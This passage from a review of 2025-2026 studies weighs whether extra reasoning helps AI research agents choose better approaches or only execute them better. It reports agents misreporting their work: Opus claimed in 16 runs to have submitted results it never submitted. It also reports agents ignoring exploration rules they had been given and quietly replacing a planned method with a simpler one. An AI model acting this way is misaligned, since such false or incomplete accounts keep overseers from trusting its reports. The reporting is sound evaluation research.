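- Astra's strategy, which is to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits those readings and base the estimates on them. The hint suggests weaker heating, shorter times or different thermometer positions.

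The warning made no detectable difference, and the general advice helped only Opus, whose score became 1.4 times better. The strategy hint helped all three models, making the interval score 2.5 times better for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku, but it raised coverage by only 4, 0 and 7 percentage points. Weston and colleagues wrote this hint after studying Astra's runs on the test tasks, so they repeated the experiment on new tasks and found similar gains.

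The agents followed the advice. On the new tasks, the hint raised the share of Opus's runs with a low-power experiment from 6% to 93%, and the share of its answers based on a single set of readings from 39% to 89%. Opus's typical error fell from 13% to 6%, but its ranges also became narrower, so they still often missed the true value.

The hint's effect depended on the flaw. When conductivity changed with temperature, the hint raised Opus's coverage from 73% to 98%, since the remedy, heating gently, was a single step included in the hint. When heat escaped through the sides, coverage stayed low, at 35% without the hint and 32% with it. The remedy for this flaw is to run short experiments that end before much heat escapes. For a glued joint, which calls for thermometers on either side of it, coverage rose only from 77% to 80%. Time and thermometer positions were also in the hint, but the agent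 still had to work out which remedy suited its plate.

The strategy hint therefore left the agents to choose part of the approach themselves. For the cracked parts, a similar hint might be to find out which mistakes are most serious and train on something that corrects them. An agent could follow that advice and still not realize that the loss function is at fault. So the limited gain in coverage doesn't prove that the agents' remaining problem was execution.

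### What effort achieved

More reasoning without a hint helped the Claude 5.5 models far more than the strategy hint did. The table compares each model's default reasoning setting with a higher one on the physics-wrong tasks. Token counts are the median output per run.

| Model and higher setting | Tokens, default / higher | Interval score | Coverage, default / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 3,500 / 47,200 | 28 times better | 62% / 97% |
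| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 2,700 / 86,100 | 7.7 times better | 56% / 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 7,400 / 95,800 | 11 times better | 49% / 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 3,300 / 19,200 | 2.1 times better | 94% / 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 20,800 / 98,300 | 1.4 times worse | 99% / 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | 8,200 / 12,200 | no clear change | 39% / 45% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, xhigh | 15,900 / 20,000 | no clear change | 20% / 17% |
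| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | 800 / 8,200 | no clear change | 22% / 21% |

In its conclusions, Opus identified the missing physics in 35% of runs at default effort, 65% at high and 92% at xhigh, according to two language models that judged the conclusions without knowing who wrote them. Even when Opus identified the missing physics at default effort, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. It also became much more selective about its data at higher effort, and at max it based its answer on a single set of readings in 99% of runs.

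This counts against the view that reasoning only improves execution, because deciding what is wrong with the simulator and which readings to trust are both part of choosing an approach. However, longer thinking didn't lead Opus to Astra's strategy. Opus got better at choosing among the data it had, but even at max effort it ran a low-power experiment, which would have given it better data, in only 18% of runs. The simulator's final fit was off by 5.1 times the measurement noise, compared with 1.4 times for Astra at default effort.

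Higher effort may also have led Opus to collect more data. At default effort, it ran about two of its four permitted experiments, while Astra ran all four. The published comparison of effort levels doesn't include the number of experiments.

Long reasoning did not help every model. Gemma wrote about ten times as many tokens with thinking on and gained nothing. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at max, but its coverage was only 38%. Weston and colleagues conclude that the Claude 5.5 models already had the ability to correct for a bad simulator and needed long reasoning to use it. That fits Hanna and Corrado's theory, in which thinking helps only if the model already has a useful behavior that a thought can trigger. Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer are weaker evidence, because their higher settings increased their output by only about 50%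 and 30%.

Fable's drop at max seems to come mostly from a cap on total input, similar to the limit that Rank and colleagues suspected. The scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, and 60 of Fable's 66 runs at max reached the cap. Opus also reached it in 33 of 198 runs at max, and none of those 33 submitted an answer. In 16 of them, Opus wrote that it had submitted its results when it had not. When Weston and colleagues repeated the 33 runs with twice the budget, Opus's coverage at max rose from 93% to 99%.

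Fable needed its default level of reasoning. At low effort, its interval score was 12 times worse, its coverage fell to 80%, and it identified the missing physics in 45% of runs instead of 89%. But Astra at its default effort reached 94% coverage with about as many tokens as Fable used at low effort. The amount of reasoning an agent needs to find a good approach can therefore differ greatly between models, even on the same tasks.

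Weston and colleagues ran three of the four conditions in the two-by-two test for the Claude 5.5 models, with the strategy hint in place of a written plan: default effort alone, default effort with the hint, and higher effort alone. Opus did far better with higher effort alone than with the hint alone, so its own reasoning more than made up for the missing advice. This is evidence that extended reasoning can replace explicit planning, at least for advice this general and in this one area of physics. They did not test higher effort with the hint, where coverage could hardly rise further but the interval score could still improve. Opus's interval score at max effort was 1.9 times worse than Astra's at max effort, and a hint that led Opus to run gentler experiments might close part of that gap.

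## Predicting which experiment will work before running it

An agent that scores higher with more reasoning may have chosen better approaches or made fewer mistakes in carrying them out. Prediction tests rule out the second explanation because the model runs no experiments and can't benefit from skill at debugging or tuning. It reads descriptions of research ideas that someone else has already tried, then predicts which one did best or how much each one changed the score. In the cracked-parts example, it would read one proposal to tune the learning rate and another to reweight the loss, and would have to predict that reweighting scores higher.

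In terms of the expected-score formula, other people have measured S(a) for every approach, and the test shows how well the model can rank those values. An agent that ranks them well can raise P(a) for the best approach. Execution still affects the test, because the model loses credit for a sound judgment if the people who tried a good idea implemented it badly.

### Experts and the models of 2025

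In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers. Each item gives a research goal and descriptions of the two ideas, without results. The correct answer is the idea that scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's training data cutoff.

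Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 51.9% of pairs, even with a program that found and summarized related papers for it. The reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better, and Wen and colleagues describe their results as no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of the 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy to 77.0%.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing also judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five researchers on each topic. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic gives 27 (60.0%), but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the best ones were chosen after their scores were known. With so few pairs, the system's lead over the majority vote is uncertain, and its lead over the best experts could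 easily be chance.

An even smaller test used 35 unpublished ideas, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. After Wen and colleagues removed ties, 33 pairs of a new idea and its baseline remained. The system correctly predicted which would perform better in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own reasoning traces, compared with 77.0% when they fine-tuned it on answers alone. They had kept only the traces that led to correct answers, but they suspect that many were still unsound, because a model that is guessing will often be right by luck. The result therefore doesn't show that good reasoning is useless for this task.

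The scoring rule may also understate the untrained models' ability. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only when both answers were right. A model that picked the same idea both times on 70% of pairs, and was right on three quarters of those, would score 52.5%, although its judgment is clearly better than chance. GPT-4.1 without the related papers scored 42.0% on a sample of 600 pairs, which suggests that the order often changed its answer. Fine-tuning may have raised scores partly by making the answers depend less on order.

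### Knowledge from earlier experiments

The fine-tuned system had learned from the results of thousands of earlier comparisons. A newer model can read such results in its prompt instead. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a research world model as one that predicts the effect of a proposed change to an experiment. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine research environments, using about 172,000 H100 GPU-hours. The environments cover training small language models from scratch, improving existing models at mathematics or programming, and making a model generate text faster.

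For each prediction, Claude Opus 5 received a description of the environment and the proposed change, usually as edits to code or settings. It then estimated how much the change would raise or lower the score. In some conditions, the prompt also contained records of earlier experiments, each listing an environment, a change and its measured effect.

The main measure is Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the changes with the real one. If there are no ties,

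ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of changes and d is the difference between a change's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and an unrelated one gives about 0. If a model ranks four changes to the cracked-parts script and swaps only the best two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Records from the same environment raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 across five environments. Records from other environments raised it less, from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pre-training environments, and the gain was clearly larger than chance in only three of them.

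Wang and colleagues tested whether records or extra reasoning helped more in one environment, which trains a language model of about 100 million parameters. Without records, raising Opus 5's effort from low to max increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records at low effort increased it to 0.892. Across 13 models, the weakest model with records also did better than the strongest without them. Correlations ranged from 0.638 to 0.896 with records and from −0.362 to 0.621 without.

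These figures nearly complete a two-by-two test in which records take the place of a written plan. The records raised the correlation by 0.28 at low effort and by the same amount at high effort, from 0.62 to 0.90, so longer reasoning did not make them less useful.

The records contain measurements, however, whereas a plan written by the same model contains only what that model already knows or can work out. An agent could reason for hours and still not know how a particular training script responds to a new learning rate. The result therefore shows that reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence, not that a reasoning model needs a separate planning phase. This fits the suggestion that high-effort agents on AI4AI-Bench chose better partly because they ran more evaluations.

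### What the records were worth

A better ranking is useful to an agent only if it leads to better experiments. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the model choose three changes from each group of 16 possible ones. They measured regret, the gap in score between the best change in the group and the best of the three chosen. The 100-million-parameter environment is scored in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Average regret there was 0.0132 bits per byte for random choice, 0.0028 for Opus 5 without records, and 0.0007 for Opus 5 with records.

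The model had therefore avoided most of the regret before it saw any records. The further improvement is smaller than the noise in a single run, since repeated runs of the unchanged script varied with a standard deviation of about 0.0054. In that environment, the records greatly improved the full ranking but made less practical difference to the choice of the top three. They mattered more in reinforcement learning for programming, where they reduced regret from 2.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

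Wang and colleagues then simulated a longer project in the 100-million-parameter environment. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available, and the model chose three to try and then saw their results. Over five simulations, the average best gain was 15.8% higher when the model started with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6% higher when it started with 244 records from four other environments.

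Every model in the comparison gets 24 new experiments, but the compute used to produce the initial records isn't counted. At the average GPU-hours per experiment in that environment, the 244 local records took about 4,400 GPU-hours, while the 24 new experiments took about 430. A team that had run those 244 experiments would also already have the best change among them, which the score doesn't include. The gain from other environments' records is smaller but more useful in practice, because a laboratory could reuse old records rather than run experiments to produce new ones.

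Reusing records of past experiments takes some judgment about when they apply. One proposal for Nanochat, a small open language model, altered Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change worsened its score by 0.036. Without seeing any records, Opus 5 had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

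### How much more reasoning adds

Three other studies from 2026 varied the amount of reasoning on different prediction tasks, and in each of them at least some models improved.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared complete programs instead of short descriptions. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 Kaggle competitions. The predictor took both programs and a report on the competition's data as input, then predicted which program would score higher.

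*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) built 11,488 pairs of published ideas from public leaderboards, mainly to train models with 8 billion parameters. It also tested GPT-5 at three effort levels. It used the strict scoring rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly with the ideas in both orders, so independent random answers would score 25%.

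In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented 288 changes to solutions for eight Kaggle competitions, of which 269 were usable. Five models then predicted the new scores. The study scored these predictions by R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

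| Model and task | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs of programs | Correct choices | 55.9% (direct answer) | 61.3% (thinking) |
| GPT-5, pairs of published ideas | Correct in both orders | 57.7% (low) | 61.1% (high) |
| Qwen3-8B before training, pairs of published ideas | Correct in both orders | 20.1% (direct answer) | 25.3% (thinking) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new ideas | R² | 0.35 (low) | 0.49 (max) |
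| Claude Fable 5.1, new ideas | R² | 0.31 (low) | 0.41 (max) |
| GPT-6 Astra, new ideas | R² | 0.28 (low) | 0.38 (max) |

The clearest evidence that reasoning improves judgment comes from the newest models. Bansal and colleagues show that, under a simple statistical model, the idea a predictor ranks highest achieves on average √R² times the best idea's gain over an average idea. By this formula, Opus 5.5's first choice would achieve 59% of that gain at low effort and 70% at max. The improvement with effort is clearly larger than chance for Astra and almost so for Opus. Effort made little difference for the two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose R² was only 0.13 and 0.18 even at maximum effort.

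The gains for the older models are harder to interpret. GPT-5 gained 3.5 points, or about 30 of 869 pairs. Because a changed answer counts as an error, this gain may reflect more consistent answers rather than better predictions. Qwen3-8B still scored about the same as random guessing.

Extra information again helped, but less than Wang and colleagues' records did. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the data report raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%, almost as large a gain as from thinking. In Bansal and colleagues' test, a description of the data and the first 20 rows improved Opus 5.5's predictions but helped the other four models little or not at all.

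Prediction was still less accurate than running the programs. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the better validation score also did better on the final test in 72.2% of pairs, while DeepSeek predicted the better program in 61.5% of pairs on the full set. DeepSeek's accuracy also varied widely between competitions. It reached 76.4% on matching phrases from patents but only 38.7% on predicting forest cover, which is worse than random guessing.

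It is also harder to separate the choice of approach from its execution when comparing complete programs than when comparing short descriptions. In many of Zheng and colleagues' pairs, both programs use the same algorithm and differ only in details. A model could pick the better of two such programs by reading code well, even if it can't predict which approach suits the data. DeepSeek did only slightly better on pairs with different algorithms (62.8%) than on pairs with the same one (60.7%).

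Bansal and colleagues checked how much an idea's result depends on who implements it. Fable and Kimi each implemented the same 66 ideas, and in 58 cases the results differed by less than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes. For small, precisely described changes like these, the idea mostly determined the result. The results of larger research ideas can depend much more on the implementer, as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

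### Recognizing a good idea and producing one

A prediction test gives the model a short list that already includes the better approach, but a research agent has to come up with the list itself. Even if the agent predicts well, it can't choose an approach that nobody has proposed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the useful reformulation of the power-grid problem in two of four runs at maximum effort, though it might have ranked that idea first if someone had suggested it.

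Bansal and colleagues' data show that a model's skill at judging ideas can differ from its skill at proposing them. Fable and Astra judged ideas about equally well, with R² values of 0.41 and 0.38, but when asked for ideas that would improve the score, Fable succeeded 88% of the time and Astra 62%. Kimi correctly predicted whether a given idea would help or hurt in 69% of cases, but succeeded only 52% of the time when proposing its own. These success rates ignore the size of the improvement, so a model could achieve a high rate by proposing safe, minor changes.

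The list was also easier to choose from than a real one. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would make the score worse, so that the set would contain both good and bad changes. An agent choosing among its own serious proposals would see fewer obvious failures and would probably find it harder to tell the proposals apart. Choosing from a longer list is also harder. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

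Even modestly accurate predictions can be useful inside a search program. Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent by adding a prediction step to AIDE. At each improvement step, the agent writes ten candidate programs, DeepSeek compares them in thinking mode, and the scaffold runs only the most promising one. On five competitions with three runs each, ForeAgent matched AIDE's best performance in a sixth of the time on average. The share of attempted improvements that raised the hidden test score increased from 30.4% to 53.5%.

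The final results improved less consistently. Of the three competitions that had also appeared in the prediction tests, ForeAgent beat AIDE on one, did slightly worse on another and matched it on the third. In this design, reasoning makes the search more efficient but doesn't replace it, because the scaffold still decides when to compare candidates and runs the winner to check it.

Reliable predictions could also reduce the number of experiments needed to train models that propose ideas. Training the Kaggle idea-giver required running every idea, but Wen and colleagues suggest using their system's predictions as the reward instead.

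### Leaked results and poor reasons

A model may know the outcome of a published experiment because it read the paper during training. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by using recent ideas and letting the system retrieve only older papers. Mule and colleagues split most of their data by idea rather than by date, so GPT-5 had probably seen many of the papers behind their main test. They argue that recalling the answers would require a model to remember thousands of comparisons, and they removed results from the descriptions. But a model could still prefer a method it remembers as the state of the art without recalling its exact score.

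Their later tests give a better idea of what the models can do without such memories. After training on outcomes alone, Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on the main test, well ahead of GPT-5. On ideas from papers in other fields, published in 2024 or later, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0% at high effort. The change of field may explain much of the drop. Only 52 pairs came entirely from 2025 or later, too few to tell whether reasoning helps with unfamiliar results. GPT-5 was right on 23 of them at low effort, 27 at medium and 25 at high.

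In the Kaggle studies, the programs and proposed changes were new, but the competitions are old and people have discussed their winning methods in public for years. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment themselves, so their experiments are the least exposed to leaks. Extra reasoning also added the least in their study, although they measured this with one model in one environment.

A model can also reach the right answer for a poor reason. To look for such shortcuts, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of losing ideas, but this barely affected their system. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might sway the system, such as complexity or a focus on a specific task. For the 289 features they kept, accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature favored the winning idea and 68.5% when it favored the losing one. The system seems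 to rely somewhat on such features, but they can't explain most of its success.

When Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its predictions, its written reasoning deteriorated. With one training method, the model stopped writing any reasoning, and when the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. With another, it cut its explanations down to brief remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent" even though the descriptions contained no dates. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, these two versions scored 65.9% and 67.5%, compared with 63.4% for the model trained on outcomes alone. Reinforcement learning may have improved the judgments, but the written reasoning can't have contributed much.

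Even a correct prediction based on sound reasoning may not identify good research. In one of Bansal and colleagues' competitions, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Fable proposed giving the classifier an input that indicates whether the column "giver_username_if_known" contained a name. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi predicted that the change would make the classifier worse. But a request has a known giver only after someone has sent the pizza, so the column presumably reveals the outcome, and the idea would be useless for predicting whether a new request will succeed.

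## Open research questions pursued over hours or days

A researcher, unlike a model in a prediction test, often starts with only a question and has to work out what would count as an answer before comparing ways to reach one. In several studies from 2026, agents had to do more of this work themselves, in runs lasting two hours to six days. The studies reached different conclusions about whether the agents were limited by how they chose what to do or by how they carried it out.

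### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't yet public and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The question in the Personas paper was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The goal of the TabPFN paper was a warning system for models that classify table rows using labeled examples given as input, without further training. The system had to raise an alarm when a model's accuracy fell on new, unlabeled data,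 and it had to use something specific to this kind of model.

Two agents each worked on one question, using Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort in OpenClaw, a scaffold that accepts models from different providers. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and six days, including a one-day extension.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
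| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents' engineering was much better than these scores suggest. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts with no technical help except the researchers' fix for one bug in OpenClaw. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

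The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the UK AISI coauthors had suggested the method, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary. Graders may also prefer their own route to an answer. The Personas grader, David Africa, commented in an aside that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". But the conference would have rejected both manuscripts without review because they exceeded its page limit.

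### How the agents got stuck

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgment of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. It got some encouraging results with the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could work. The agents could have started helper agents with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to start over.

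The agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, such as the one about the hand-picked personality traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame the format of the reviews, which listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools.

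The graders' comments suggest that the two agents needed different help. The Personas agent set out to show that training a trait would change other behaviors, but dropped this goal when an early test found no effect. Africa largely blamed small, poorly justified datasets for the agent's failure to produce harmful behavior in its tests, so a better experiment might have saved the idea. An agent on the cracked-parts task could drop the best approach in the same way. If it tried reweighting the loss on only 200 photographs, about four would show cracks, too few to reveal an improvement.

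Unlike the Personas agent, which needed to test its idea more fairly, the TabPFN agent seems to have been right to reject the signals it tested. The grader, Viet Nguyen, wrote that they don't work in his experience either, but he objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the conclusion that no signal could work. The agent needed to come up with another idea.

The remaining failures were in project management. The agents' reviewing agent mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the human graders rejected outright, so its reviews may not have shown how far the work was from a publishable paper. Both agents used less than half of their model budgets, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review.

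### Plans the agents didn't follow

Some of the planning in these runs came from outside the agents. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early in trial runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing. A helper agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. In the final runs, the agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them.

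A separate planning model doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a plan. In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro turned research ideas into step-by-step plans, which Claude Code carried out using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three of the four projects failed, and in all three the agent drifted from the plan. One plan combined a learned simulator with a tree search. Training was so slow that the agent hit its limits after 1% of the steps, and it rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method that left out the central idea. The fourth project produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

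Trehan and Chopra ran no comparison without the planner, so their study doesn't show whether the plans helped. It does show that execution failures can change the approach. An agent that can't get the planned method to run may replace it without saying so, and the final result then tests a different method from the one planned.

### The same questions without extended reasoning

Before the final runs, Kirgis and colleagues also gave the same two questions to Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off. In these dry runs, the agents showed the same failure modes. They also skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days instead of working closer to the deadline. The researchers considered the results too poor to send to the papers' authors for grading.

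Extra reasoning therefore seems to have made the agents more persistent and better at reading and writing, but not to have stopped them from committing early to a weak approach and staying with it. This fits the view that reasoning mainly improves execution. The literature review is a partial exception, because knowing what others have tried is part of choosing what to try next.

The comparison is weak evidence, however. Without grades for the dry runs, nobody knows how much the quality of the choices changed. Both sets of runs had the same failure modes, but the failures may have differed greatly in degree, since an agent that explores for five minutes and one that explores for five hours can both be said to commit too early. Between the dry runs and the final runs, the researchers also added the exploration rule and had Claude Fable 5 revise the scaffold to address the earlier failures,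 so they can't credit the improvement to reasoning alone. The persistence of the failures is more informative, because they continued despite both the extra reasoning and the added instructions.

Two papers are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would still fail on both of these a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demand creativity, and agents may do better on more incremental research.

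The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at a setting called "ultra" that coordinates several agents. The OpenClaw bug had forced 14 restarts in the original TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Sol did not have this problem, but the researchers judged that it also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. This helps rule out a problem specific to Opus or OpenClaw. The researchers report no grades from the paper's authors for this run.

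Sol spent most of its budget moving between hypotheses before it began larger tests of one candidate, and it ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left. Opus had committed too early and left money unspent. Sol also found and used a dataset with a real-world shift in the data, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Because Sol ran only at "ultra", this check doesn't show how it would have done with less reasoning.

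### Supplying the published idea

The shadow evaluations had no hint condition, in which the agent receives the authors' solution. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) included one in *ResearchGym*. They took the code of five papers published in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods it had beaten. GPT-5, at high effort and running in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the older methods.

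The main measure is the agent's score divided by the removed method's score, so 1 means the agent matched the published result. In the hint condition, the agent received a short description of the removed method's core idea, without code or settings. The table's second column shows the result for the best older method supplied with the task, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Best supplied method | Average of three runs, no hint | Best of three runs, no hint | One run with hint |
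|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with text | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Replaying experience in reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

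Only one of the 15 runs without a hint beat the supplied methods. That run, on time series, improved one accuracy measure from 0.448 to 0.589 but scored 0.525 on the other, below the best supplied method's 0.573.

In continual learning, where a model must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, the agent given a hint implemented the published idea faithfully and scored 0.89. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this comparable to the best run without the hint, whose score they report as 0.90 in their discussion and 0.94 in their main results. They conclude that execution limits performance more than ideas do.

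In the expected-score formula, the hint raises P(a) for the published approach to nearly 1, so the agent's score is roughly its S(a) for that approach. The researchers had checked that the original method closely reproduced its published results in their setup, so a competent implementation would score about 1. The agent scored 0.89, below even the 0.99 that an older method in its own folder could achieve. The shortfall must come mostly from execution, including choosing the settings that the hint left out.

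The reinforcement-learning task is an extreme example of the problem. The published method trains a generative model to create extra training experience for a game-playing program. The hinted agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the program earned an average of 71 points instead of 4,102. In a separate hinted run on continual learning, with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the training crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent looked at the unchanged log at least six times that evening and noticed the old timestamp, but decided that the output was probably delayed.

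However, one hinted run per task can't show whether hints help, because the runs without a hint varied widely. On continual learning, their standard deviation was 0.39, almost as large as their average. Comparing one hinted run with the best of three others is also biased against the hint, since a hinted run would win only a quarter of the time if the hint had no effect. The hinted run beat the average of the ordinary runs on three of the five tasks, two of them by a wide margin. On the materials task, it scored 0.83, while only one of the three ordinary runs produced a valid result. The remark that hints barely help is therefore fair for the best run on continual learning, but not for the five tasks as a whole.

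The best approach for an expert may also be a bad one for the agent. The generative model in the reinforcement-learning task gave GPT-5 many more ways to fail than a simpler method would have. A hint toward a more manageable idea might have helped, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5 had already chosen as well as it could. Similarly, Weston and colleagues' strategy hint worked best when the remedy was a single step that the hint described.

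Other evidence from ResearchGym suggests that the agents chose from a narrow range of methods. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every agent combined a small set of added weights with a penalty for changing important old ones. These methods had different names but were essentially the same. The published method instead separates the size of each weight update from its direction. Zhong and colleagues' plug-in skills were meant to prevent a similar early narrowing. Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but found no further improvement.

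### Scoring framing, execution and feedback control

Hints test one decision near the start of a run. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to score three parts of the whole process. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, such as fine-tuning models, speeding up programs and writing efficient GPU code. Runs were limited to between 2 and 12 hours, and all models worked in Claude Code. Agents saved a version of their work in every round, and an automatic verifier scored each version from 0 to 1, based on the starting code and an expert's solution.

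Solution framing asks whether the agent's chosen directions lead quickly to a good score. If h is the best verifier score so far, then

framing = (average h in rounds 1–5 + average h in rounds 6–10 + average h in rounds 11–20) / 3

In a run with fewer than 20 rounds, the last value of h fills the remaining places. Execution asks whether the saved versions work:

execution = average of g × d(n) over all rounds after the start

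Here g is 1 if the version runs and passes any correctness test, and 0 otherwise. The number n counts failed attempts to build the program before that version, and d(n) falls from 1 with no failures to 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and finally 0.50 with four or more. Feedback control covers what happens after a good or bad result:

feedback control = (retention + recovery) / 2

Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. Recovery is the share of a lost score that the agent regains, divided by the number of rounds it takes and reduced further for extra tests between rounds. If the score drops several times in a run, recovery is the average across those drops. If the score never drops, feedback control equals retention.

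Suppose the starting code for a task scores 0 and the agent's next three versions score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50. All three work, but the second needed one repair. Framing is 0.54, execution is 0.95, and feedback control is 0.42 because the agent ends below its best score. If the agent restores the 0.60 version in the next round, feedback control rises to 1 and framing stays the same.

| Model | Final score | Framing | Execution | Feedback control |
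|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Range of all seven models | 0.502–0.739 | 0.473–0.612 | 0.880–0.967 | 0.772–0.928 |

Framing most consistently distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Opus leads on both framing and the final score, and LongCat ranks sixth on both. Execution varies less because every model usually delivers working code. Feedback control varies the most but doesn't follow the final ranking, since LongCat has the highest value.

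This doesn't establish that better ideas explain the stronger models' lead. The framing score uses the verifier's scores for finished code, so a good idea with a slow implementation gets a low framing score. The execution score barely reflects the slowness, because it measures only whether the code works and how many builds failed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two Gemini runs on a task to speed up a component of language models arrived at the same high-level plan, but only one had the finely tuned code that made it fast. The formulas would count that difference as framing. The framing score also overlaps heavily with the final score, which comes from the same kind of test, so some agreement between their rankings is inevitable.

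More detailed measurements show where individual models lost points. The final test is separate from the tests during the run, so its average can be slightly higher than their best score.

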